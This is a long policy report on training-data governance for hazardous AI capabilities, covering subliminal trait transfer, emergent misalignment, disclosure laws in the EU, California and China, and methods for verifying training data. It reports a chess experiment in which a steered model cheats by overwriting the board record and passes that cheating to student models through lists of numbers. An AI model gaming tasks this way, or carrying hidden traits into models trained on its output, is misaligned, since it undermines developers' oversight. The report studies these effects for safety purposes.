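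Another experiment tested whether a student model could learn to predict the outputs of a newly created small neural network with random parameters, an ability no model could have picked up from the web. A teacher model trained on 50,000 examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and the student trained only on unrelated text from the teacher, with all digits removed. The student's answers explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's answers and 27% for the best simple linear formula. This worked only when the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible next words. Training on the text alone taught the student only the format of the answers.

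When Dubiński and colleagues gave the letter-counting teacher's answers to a student from a different model family, the student scored 9.5%, about the same as its control. The effect therefore seemed to require the teacher and student to share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this by training many small models on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from models without a favourite.

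| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

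A shared base model makes the effect much stronger, but some transfer happens without one. The largest effects between different models often appeared only after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

Nief and colleagues are more sceptical of the effect. They found that it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter used in fine-tuning and vanished when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt, with a student model choosing the wolf in 50.4% of answers when given the same instructions as in training and 12.9% when given none. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when fine-tuning all the parameters of a small model, so adapters can't be the whole explanation. The effect is still fragile, and Dubiński and colleagues call their own results an existence proof that provides little evidence about commercial training.

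### Tagging the generator

Content tags can't catch this kind of transfer, because they would correctly label the data as lists of numbers, which doesn't reveal the trait. Token tags might work in principle. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), most of the effect depends on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens, and ignoring those positions in training mostly removes it. But to find them, a developer has to know which trait to look for and have a teacher without that trait for comparison.

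Tagging synthetic data with the model that generated it is more promising. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that both the generator and its prompts affect the traits a student model acquires, so the tag would have to record both. It should also record the generator's fine-tuning, so that a dataset of cooking questions from a model fine-tuned on virology would carry a virology flag.

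Such flags could easily become useless, since almost every capable model has trained on some biology. A developer could limit them to what the generator learned after it diverged from the student's base model, because the student has already trained on the rest. The table above suggests that generators closely related to the student deserve the most attention, but it doesn't justify exempting the others.

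In on-policy distillation, there is no generated dataset to tag, because the student model writes the text itself and the teacher model supplies only the probability of each possible next word. Tang and colleagues removed animal references from the text and still found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In related tests, removing the animal names from the teacher's probabilities greatly reduced the transfer. A record for this kind of training has to be attached to the training run and name the teacher.

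### Broad changes from narrow training

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour outside that task. Nief and colleagues trace this finding, known as emergent misalignment, to a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues. Kowal's team used the effect to test its attribution method, with models that turned malicious after training on harmful medical advice or insecure code.

Subject tags on such data would be accurate but of little use, because "medicine" covers both good and bad advice. A tag for the defect, such as "insecure code", would be more useful. Kowal's team partly succeeded in removing the responsible examples, which suggests that a developer can find the cause if the dataset is small. Recording that a model has had narrow fine-tuning would also help, because evaluators would then know to test behaviour well outside the subject of the data.

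Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence against tagging dangerous knowledge than it may appear, because it spreads a tendency rather than knowledge. A model that starts giving malicious answers doesn't learn any virology in the process. Emergent misalignment could still make matters worse if the model already had this knowledge and had been declining to share it.

### Abilities learned from reward

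Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-scoring attempts at a task more likely. In a simple version, the update after each attempt is:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × (reward − average reward) × gradient of the attempt's log probability

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts to break into a practice server and ten succeed. Those ten have above-average rewards, so the training update raises the probability of the steps in those attempts, and more of the next thousand succeed. Nobody wrote a document describing the successful technique. The model trains only on the task description and its own attempts, and those attempts didn't exist when the developer tagged the data.

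The general finding in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* about gains from post-training doesn't show how much of a model's coding or hacking ability comes from reward. A developer could estimate that share by testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Both tests should allow many attempts per task. Otherwise, the developer might think an ability is new when the model already had it but rarely succeeded. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics to better datasets and to training methods for "reasoning", including reinforcement learning. It adds that open theorem-proving models rely on large amounts of data, often synthetic, and that models now produce and check much of this data themselves.

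An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows how reward can produce a behaviour without any text about it. They used a chess exercise that a model can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the record of the board. The original model tried to cheat in 10.9% of games. The researchers then searched by trial and error for a single vector to add to the model's internal activity, rewarding candidates that won games and cheated more seriously. With the best vector, the model tried to cheat in nearly every game and won 90.6% of games. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, the search didn't change the model's parameters. It also strengthened a tendency that the model already had. The altered model then wrote 100,000 lists of numbers, and student models trained on these lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games.

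Tagging the environment (the task, its tools and its scoring rules) would help here if the tag recorded which tools the model had and which strategies earned a reward. Someone tagging this exercise by subject would label it chess, even though it rewards tampering with files. A developer probably has far fewer environments than documents, so experts could review many of them by hand. They would need to review them again after training, because a model may find a way to score that the designers didn't foresee.

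Labels for the training method could complement these tags. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of modifying a trained model by features such as what changes, how long the change lasts and what data the method needs. One type of data in the scheme is tasks with verifiable answers. From that label, an auditor could learn that a model had been trained by trial and reward, but not whether the tasks were algebra problems or break-ins, so the label would need a subject tag beside it. The paper also repeats other researchers' warning that rules based on computing power can overlook techniques that change behaviour a great deal with very little computation. Adding one list of numbers to a model's activity, as in the chess exercise, is such a technique.

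### What a model still has to read

The obvious reply to all these experiments is an extension of how O'Brien and colleagues explain why filtering works for precise knowledge. Much of that knowledge is arbitrary, such as how strongly a particular mutation affected a virus in a particular laboratory, and a model that never reads it can only guess. Rathi and Radford's filtered models lost medical ability, which supports this view.

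The experiments above don't contradict it as much as they first seem to. The roughly 5,000 distances to City 50337 contained, in another form, the information that it was Paris. The student that learned to imitate a random network got the ability from a teacher trained on 50,000 examples, and a tag that passed from those examples to the teacher's outputs would have recorded them as the source.

Marosi and Antal found a clear case of something a model has to learn directly from data. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text, in which a repeated digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. A model that had never been trained to predict the closing digits gave the right one a probability of 0.0004, so its general progress in chemistry had not taught it the convention. After only two training steps with those digits restored, the probability was 0.36.

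Zeng and colleagues found a similar result with the number zero. They trained small models, the largest about the size of GPT-2, on 10,000 sums in which zero appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. The models then failed on sums that involved zero as a number. They improved greatly after training on tens or hundreds of such sums, and models that had already trained on English text with the mathematics removed needed about half as many examples as those that hadn't. Because these models are tiny by current standards, their initial failure is much weaker evidence about large models than the speed at which they later learned is.

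A missing fact may also slow reinforcement learning, which can only reward attempts the model makes. If each attempt has a 0.0004 chance of including a necessary step, the model will need 2,500 attempts on average to get its first success. That many attempts is feasible for a quick computer exercise but quite impractical for an experiment with live cells. If the task needs two such steps, and they are independent, the average rises to 6.25 million attempts.

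A small drop in accuracy after filtering doesn't necessarily mean that a model inferred the missing facts from other text. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported facts in Wikipedia, their model's accuracy on those facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points. But the unfiltered model hadn't learned most of them to begin with, and a model can pick the right answer on a multiple-choice test without knowing it.

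The reply is therefore strongest for names, conventions and measurements, and weakest for judgement that a model can develop by training on related material, as the chess models did. Virology involves both. A model can get most of the laboratory measurements that Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict only from a source that contains them, but it may learn to plan an experiment or work out why one failed from ordinary biology that nobody proposes to withhold.

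## Disclosure laws, developers' practice and what outsiders can verify

A developer knows whether its model was trained on particular laboratory measurements, or on text generated by a model fine-tuned on virology. Outsiders usually have to rely on what the developer tells them. The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, and China has a standard for how providers should check theirs. The people who wrote these rules were mostly concerned with copyright, privacy and illegal content, so the rules are poorly suited to hazardous knowledge.

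### The EU's public summary

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required every company that releases a new general-purpose AI (GPAI) model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the model's training content. The rule also covers open-weight models, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, and how much detail it requires depends on where the data came from.

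| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for any that exceed 3% of all the public data of that type (text, images and so on); a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and of what type |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| The developer's own web crawling | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of website, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
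| Users | Whether it used their data, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market, and some information about any others |

Developers report the total size of their training data only in broad bands. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so the middle one covers a ten-thousandfold range. Developers don't have to disclose what share of the data comes from each source.

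The 3% threshold is also much too high to reveal a hazardous collection. If a model's public text datasets total 10 trillion tokens, its developer doesn't have to name a dataset of 300 billion tokens, which is more than half of everything O'Brien and colleagues' models trained on. The virology collection in Roland and colleagues' main test had about 40 million tokens, so it would be several thousand times too small to require naming.

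The field for synthetic data is more useful because it identifies the generator, whose traits can pass to models trained on its output. But developers don't have to report the prompts they used. If the generator is unreleased, they have to describe its training data only if they know it, and only as much as is needed to let people exercise their rights or to prevent developers from getting around the other fields. Reinforcement learning environments have no field of their own, so a developer would presumably report them under "other sources".

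Only one field comes close to covering hazards. In it, developers must describe in general terms how they removed content that is illegal in the EU, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. A virology paper in a scientific journal is legal, so a developer that removed it would have no reason to mention it there.

Since August 2026, the AI Office, which enforces the rule for the Commission, has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but the Commission has ruled out checking whether individual works were used to train a model.

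The AI Act also requires most developers to keep technical documentation on how they obtained, selected and filtered their data, and to give it to the AI Office on request. This documentation is not public, but a regulator interested in hazardous data would learn more from it than from the public summary.

### California's law and the challenge to it

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to the public since January 2022. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the twelve items that a developer must cover in a "high-level summary". They include who owned the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The summary must also cover the number and types of data points, any cleaning, and the use of synthetic data.

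Developers must also describe how their datasets further the system's intended purpose. This requirement comes closer to linking data to what a model can do than anything in the European or Chinese rules. A developer could write that it bought two million chemistry papers to make its model better at chemistry, but nothing in the statute clearly rules out a general answer, such as that all its data helps the model understand and produce text.

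The law sets no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in December 2025. It argues that the law unconstitutionally forces it to speak, is too vague, and takes its property by exposing trade secrets. A federal judge refused on 4 March 2026 to block enforcement while the case continues, and xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November, the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and mentioned recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One judge did ask the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by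 28 November, so developers still have to comply.

The appeal is only about temporary relief, but the court's reasoning could affect laws that more directly address dangerous abilities. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that its law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine transparency requirements in California's SB 53, Illinois' SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act.

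### China's limit on harmful content

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, on basic security requirements for generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. It grew out of a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. Under TC260-003, a provider checks a sample from each source before collecting data and rejects the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. The provider checks again after collection. Reviewers also read at least 4,000 random items from the whole training set, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

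Providers report the results to regulators when they seek permission to offer a service to the public. The standard is formally voluntary, but following it is the obvious way to get that permission.

Unlike the European and Californian rules, this one requires providers to judge what their data contains, and it sets a numerical limit. But the categories are mostly political and social. The 2024 document lists 31 risks under headings such as violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. It mentions malware and biological and chemical weapons as things providers should watch, but sets no limit for data about them.

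A similar test wouldn't work well for hazardous knowledge. If 0.1% of a collection concerned dangerous virology, a sample of 4,000 items would contain about four such documents. The collection could contain forty times as many of these documents and still pass the test.

| | EU template | California's AB 2013 | Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the results | The public | The public | Regulators |
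| Sorts data by source | Yes, in some detail | Yes, in general terms | Yes, providers check each source |
| Sorts data by legal status | Partly | Yes | Yes, with a broad idea of illegal content |
| Sorts data by hazard | No | No | Political and social harms, not dangerous skills |
| Links a category to a capability | No | Only through the "intended purpose" | No |

### What developers have published

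The largest companies were slow to comply with the EU rule. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four from smaller organisations and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published by then as short passages that looked nothing like the required form. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggests that the companies were taking advantage of the year before the Commission could enforce the rule.

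Enforcement seems to have helped. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has kept counting the public summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count as of 7 August. The lab's later count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one. In August the lab found only one Chinese company with a summary. The later list also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

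The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Apertus, a family of models from Switzerland's national AI initiative, received an A and an A+. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+.

These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much anyone can learn about the data. Bria AI scored an A for the usefulness of its Bria 3.2 summary partly because it reported using only licensed data, and the form requires very little information about licensed data. The graders also had no access to the training data, so they couldn't check whether the answers were true.

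Some omissions would matter to anyone looking for hazardous content. As of August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form explicitly requires this. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content, so it is unclear whether it did. Google covered families of models with one document, even where the models differed significantly.

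The first Californian disclosures were no more specific. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes those from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad. According to Popular AI, OpenAI grouped the data for all its systems into a few source categories, such as public material and data from partners, and reported that it had been collecting data since around 2018.

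### What system cards report about hazardous data

Developers are more likely to mention hazard filtering in system cards or model cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. Rathi and Radford wrote in February 2026 that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety. The cards give little detail about what that filtering involves.

OpenAI made one of the clearest statements about filtering training data in its model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025. It said it had filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material built for GPT-4o. In its GPT-5 system card, from the same month, OpenAI described classifiers for harmful content in general and gave sexual material involving minors as an example.

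Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists "safety filtering" among the processing steps but doesn't name a category. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 system card and xAI's Grok 4 model card both describe their filtering as deduplication and classification. None of these five documents reports how much text the developer removed for safety or compares the model with one trained on unfiltered data.

The existing measurements come from research. Chen's team at Anthropic trained models for its experiment, so outsiders can't tell from the result what the company filtered out of the training data for any Claude model it sells. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 were more open, naming the kinds of viral data they had left out.

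Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Someone with the full list of filtered terms could write hazardous documents that avoid them. Publishing a percentage for each broad category would carry much less risk, as would describing how the developer defined the category and who checked the labels.

Without these details, an outsider who finds that a model won't answer questions about virology can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has it but has learned to refuse. The difference matters most for an open-weight model, which anyone can fine-tune.

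### What a regulator could conclude from one summary

The Apertus summary was the best in Blankvoort and colleagues' study, so it is a fair test of what the EU form can achieve. It covers four models, two with 8 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. The Swiss team filled in every field and marked those that didn't apply. Judging by the study's section scores, the team apparently declared that all its data came from public datasets, and that it used no private data, did no crawling of its own and generated no synthetic data itself.

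Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the larger models learned virology from hazardous papers. It could follow the links to the main datasets, download a sample and run a classifier over it to estimate roughly how much virology was available. If it trusted the declaration, it could also rule out some explanations, such as a secret licensing deal with a journal.

The summary wouldn't show how much of the virology the models trained on. The form doesn't require developers to report the mix of training data, and a developer that used only part of a dataset only has to describe its general approach to selecting that part. Datasets below the 3% threshold might have only a general description. The declaration about synthetic data is also less informative than it looks, because developers report synthetic text from a public dataset under public datasets.

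For Apertus, the regulator could go further because the Swiss team also released the code it used to prepare the data, which the law doesn't require. An outsider with enough computing power could rebuild and tag much of the training set. With most commercial summaries, the regulator couldn't start, because it wouldn't know which version of Common Crawl to download.

Neither the form nor the code would show that virology papers gave Apertus any particular ability, which would still take a matched filtering experiment.

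### Recomputing part of a training run

A complete disclosure can still be false. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes proof-of-training-data, a way for a developer to prove what data a model was trained on.

The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, which includes the data in the order the model trained on it, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the model's parameters saved at regular intervals). The developer also gives the verifier a cryptographic hash of these files. A hash is a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them, so the developer can't change the transcript later without the verifier being able to tell.

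The developer also has to commit in advance to a random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. If the developer could choose these later, it might start from parameters it had already trained in secret.

To check the transcript, the verifier picks two checkpoints, trains from the earlier one on the declared data and compares the result with the later one. The two rarely match exactly, because processors can add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently, so the verifier has to accept small discrepancies. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip, but only with small models.

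Repeating the entire run would take as much compute as the original, so Choi and colleagues added a check that takes less, based on short-term memorisation. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. If a developer correctly reports which documents came just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should predict them better than similar text it hasn't trained on. If it doesn't, it probably trained on something else. The verifier can test every checkpoint this way because it only has to run the model, not train it.

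In experiments on small language models, these checks caught a wide range of false transcripts, including every attack known from earlier work on proving that training took place. They are much weaker against a developer that trains on all the data it declared plus a small amount it didn't. The model passes the memorisation check because it was trained on the declared text. The verifier would find the extra data only if it repeated the part of training that used that data and the resulting change was larger than the discrepancies the verifier accepts.

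Suppose a run has 10,000 stretches, and the developer added undeclared data to 100 of them. If the verifier repeats 300 stretches chosen at random, at about 3% of the cost of training, it will probably hit at least one:

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the developer altered only one stretch, the chance drops to 3%. In a run as large as O'Brien's, a stretch would contain 55 million tokens, so a developer could add a virology collection like Roland's without doubling its length. The verifier could improve its odds by always repeating the last few stretches, where a developer might add a final round of fine-tuning, and by checking that the last checkpoint is identical to the released model.

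Proof-of-training-data also shows only which text a model trained on. A developer could submit an accurate transcript even if its classifier had labelled thousands of hazardous papers as harmless. The verifier would have to retag a sample to discover the errors.

### Canary strings and membership tests

The verifier in Choi's scheme needs the data, the code and every checkpoint. Someone without that access can only look for traces of particular texts in the finished model.

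Canary strings, which Hausenloy and colleagues want authors to put in dangerous documents, can provide such a trace. For example, a journal could pick a string at random from a million candidates and print it in one paper. An auditor would then rank all million by how well the model predicts them. If the model never trained on the paper, the printed string would have only a one-in-a-million chance of ranking first, so a first-place rank would be strong evidence that the model trained on it. The auditor needs the model's probabilities to rank the strings, and some companies don't provide them.

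A low rank proves little, because the developer might have deleted the string and kept the paper, or the model might not have memorized a string that appeared only once. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted made-up sentences in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They couldn't detect medium-length sentences that appeared 100 times. For longer sentences that appeared 1,000 times, detection reached an AUC of 0.75. The AUC is the chance that a test scores a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. A developer that removes duplicate passages would probably delete most of the copies.

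Developers sometimes miss canaries that they have good reason to look for. The files of BIG-bench, a large collection of test questions, contain a canary so that developers can filter the files out of training data. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 technical report that parts of BIG-bench had got into the model's training data anyway.

Membership tests look for signs that a model trained on a text that nobody marked in advance. Most check whether the model predicts the text better than expected. Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that they barely beat guessing in most cases. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a stronger method that requires training many comparison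 models, but still got an AUC below 0.7 in realistic conditions.

An AUC of 0.7 would be poor evidence in a dispute. If the scores for used and unused texts followed bell curves of equal width, a test that wrongly flagged 5% of unused texts as used would correctly flag only about 18% of the used ones.

Even the 5% may be optimistic. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors usually can't measure the false-positive rate. To measure it, they would need texts that resemble the suspect ones but that the model certainly didn't train on. Articles published after the model's release differ in subject and vocabulary, and a test may detect that difference instead. Random canaries avoid this problem because the printed canary is chosen at random from the same set as the unused ones.

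Testing a whole collection works better than testing one document, because many weak signals add up. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) combined several membership tests and correctly distinguished training text from held-out text in different parts of a public dataset, with no false positives. This suits tagging fairly well, because a regulator usually cares about a category and not a single paper. An archive of restricted virology could prepare for such a test by permanently withholding a random selection of its papers. If a model then predicted the released papers consistently better than the withheld ones, that would suggest its developer had trained it on the released papers.

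### Logs signed by the hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, using a secret key from the manufacturer. An attestation for a training run would confirm which program processed which data to produce which parameters, identifying each by its hash. An auditor could follow a chain of attestations from the starting parameters to the released model without seeing the data.

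*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) is a small version of this that attests to properties such as a model's accuracy and the make-up of its training set. In principle, the idea seems straightforward to apply to a hazard filter. The developer would run an approved classifier inside the protected area, and the processor would attest that only documents below the threshold went on to training. No developer appears to have published such attestations for the full training of a leading model, which would involve thousands of processors.

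Attestation works unless someone steals a signing key or breaks into the protected area, and then the log can contain anything, so it doesn't have an error rate in the way that membership tests do. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept data travelling between a processor and its memory. Researchers used it to extract signing keys from Intel machines and showed that it could also undermine Nvidia's attestations.

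The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the machine. Chipmakers often exclude physical attacks from the threats their products protect against, since cloud customers mainly worry about remote intruders. But in a training audit, the party with a motive to cheat may own the building where the machine is kept. A regulator that relied on attested logs would also need seals, cameras or inspections to detect physical tampering.

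### Showing that nothing else went into the model

A positive canary or membership test shows that a model probably trained on a particular text. A developer that claims to have removed all hazardous virology from its training data has to show that the model trained on none of it. Negative results for a thousand known papers wouldn't establish that, because the model might have trained on other papers or on paraphrases.

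A complete replay of training would come closest to proof. If the verifier starts from random parameters, trains only on the declared data and arrives at exactly the released model, then undeclared data played no direct part. This requires a second training run, so it is realistic only for small models and perhaps for short fine-tuning runs.

An unbroken chain of attestations would support the same conclusion with less effort, as long as the hardware was sound. The final hash in the chain has to match that of the model the company runs. Outsiders can check this for an open-weight model by calculating the hash themselves. For a private model, they would need attestations from the servers that answer users' questions.

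Undeclared data could still affect a model through the declared data. A developer could secretly train a second model on restricted papers, then use it to write harmless-looking exercises for training the first. The replay and the attested log would both correctly show only the exercises. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that data needs so little hardware that people can store and move it where regulators are unlikely to notice. To rule this out, the verifier would need a record of how every model that generated training data was itself trained, and the same for any models that generated data for those.

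### Trade secrets and inspection

Developers have plausible reasons to keep their data private. Mondaq calls the selection and processing of training data a model's "secret recipe" and reports worries that competitors could use a detailed disclosure to copy a company's strategy. In its appeal, xAI argued that rivals could learn which data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. According to Popular AI, California's lawyers replied that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

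Supporters of disclosure argue that secrecy leaves the public dependent on the companies. In its brief in the case, described on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues that technology companies control information about how their systems are built and how they affect public debate. The state claims "an important governmental interest" in giving the public this information, according to Weld's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* (2026).

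The argument for secrecy is strongest for the exact mix of data and the names of suppliers, both of which the Commission deliberately left out of its form. It is weaker for hazard filtering, because a competitor would gain little commercially from learning that a developer removed 5% of its biology documents or that two virologists had checked the labels. The security argument against publishing the flagged documents themselves is much stronger.

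Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosure won't make companies accountable while the practices, standards and rationales behind their systems remain hidden. Revealing these for hazardous data would mean publishing how a developer defined each category, where it set the classifier's threshold and why. A biosecurity expert would learn far less from a list of the most-crawled websites, even if developers started providing one.

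A regulator could inspect most of the remaining secrets without making them public. It could examine the tags and a sample of the text under a duty of confidentiality, ideally on the developer's premises so that no copy leaves. The public would then have to trust the regulator, and the regulator would need staff who can assess both virology and machine learning.

A developer could also file hashes of its training data, tags and checkpoints when it trains a model, and disclose the originals only if a regulator later investigates. The hashes would reveal almost nothing to competitors, and the developer couldn't alter the records after an incident without detection. But it would have to keep the originals for years, including the hazardous documents it had filtered out, which creates a security risk.

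## Whether data controls can replace compute or model controls

A regulator that struggles to check a developer's training data could instead regulate the computing power used for training (compute-level controls) or the finished model and how people use it (model-level controls). Some researchers want data rules to largely replace these controls, while others want data rules in addition to them.

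### The case against compute thresholds

Most rules on computing power set a threshold in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations that training takes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until the government revoked it. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither rule imposes duties based on the computing power a model uses after training.

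Gupta and colleagues argue that such thresholds miss small models trained on the right data. Their main example is image segmentation, which means dividing a picture into regions that each show one kind of object. People use it to assess damage to buildings and to pick out targets. A common segmentation test scores how closely the region a model marks matches the correct one, with 100 being a perfect match. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4.

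This shows that a model's size is a poor guide to a narrow ability. It's weaker evidence that data is a better guide, because UniLSeg was built for segmentation and PaliGemma for many tasks, so they differ in design as well as training data. Another example from the same paper is stronger evidence. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was far behind GPT-3.5 at question answering, but outperformed it after being fine-tuned to make better use of retrieved documents.

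Thresholds also go out of date. Gupta and colleagues estimated in 2024 that none of the largest models had reached the American threshold. The biggest training runs probably passed it in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. By then, the order no longer applied. Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose, and Ansari describes four ways that other researchers have identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power when the model answers. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make many attempts at each question or reason for longer.

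Data controls can apply earlier than compute or model controls. Gupta and colleagues argue that if a developer removes a category of text before training, the model never acquires the harmful ability and nobody uses computing power to create it. They add that governments already have laws on personal information, classified documents and child sexual abuse material, which they could extend to training data without defining a "frontier model". Extending these laws would save work for material that is already illegal to hold or share, but not for a virology paper in a public journal.

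Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, make training data the main basis for oversight and keep compute as a possible trigger for closer scrutiny. Reddie also co-wrote the paper by Gupta's team. Frazier and Reddie focus mostly on whether a model suits its intended use. For instance, a model trained on medical literature from North American hospitals may do badly with records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. They suggest ratings like those for video games, based on the data's subjects, origin and age. Such a rating would help a clinic choose a model, but it would be of little use in judging what a malicious user could do with one.

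### Whether Gupta's two assumptions still hold

Gupta and colleagues say their analysis would need revisiting if either of two assumptions failed. The first is that no powerful model can reason without having memorised some data. This still holds in 2026. Every leading language model learns from an enormous amount of text.

Even if models need data to learn skills, withholding virology papers restricts a model's skill in virology only if that skill depends on those papers in particular. Marosi and Antal's chess models learned to choose good replies to check without training on any such replies, and reinforcement learning can produce skills that no document describes. Neither result shows that models can learn skills without data, since those models had learned from plenty of other data.

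The second assumption is that dataset distillation is a long way off. Nobody appears to have shrunk a large language model's training data to a handful of examples that teach a new model the same abilities. But an attacker rarely starts with a new model. Marosi and Antal's models, having learned the rest of chess, needed less than 1% of the usual data to learn the withheld skill. So a small amount of data may already be enough to teach an existing model a simple skill. The assumption looks safer for large bodies of fact, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted long fine-tuning on biology papers.

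Hausenloy and colleagues see the same danger in designs that learn from less data, because a developer can assemble a small dangerous dataset without attracting attention.

### Why chips are easier to control than data

The strongest argument for controlling compute is that it is practical, because few companies supply AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares AI chips with the goods that nuclear exporters control. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. A government can therefore start to identify who can train the largest models by asking a few suppliers who their customers are.

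The largest training runs are also hard to hide. Belfield cites a projection that a run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much power as a city of a million people. Only five to ten companies, each doing such a run once or twice a year, would need close supervision, and smaller developers would be left alone. Governments could also make access to chips conditional on following the rules, which would give them leverage over companies and countries that would otherwise not comply.

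Data has almost none of these advantages. Suppose a laboratory measures how well thousands of variants of a virus evade antibodies, and someone leaks the file. Hausenloy and colleagues list several properties of data that would make it hard to control from then on:

- Data is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. The laboratory still has its file and may never notice the theft. A stolen chip leaves an empty slot.
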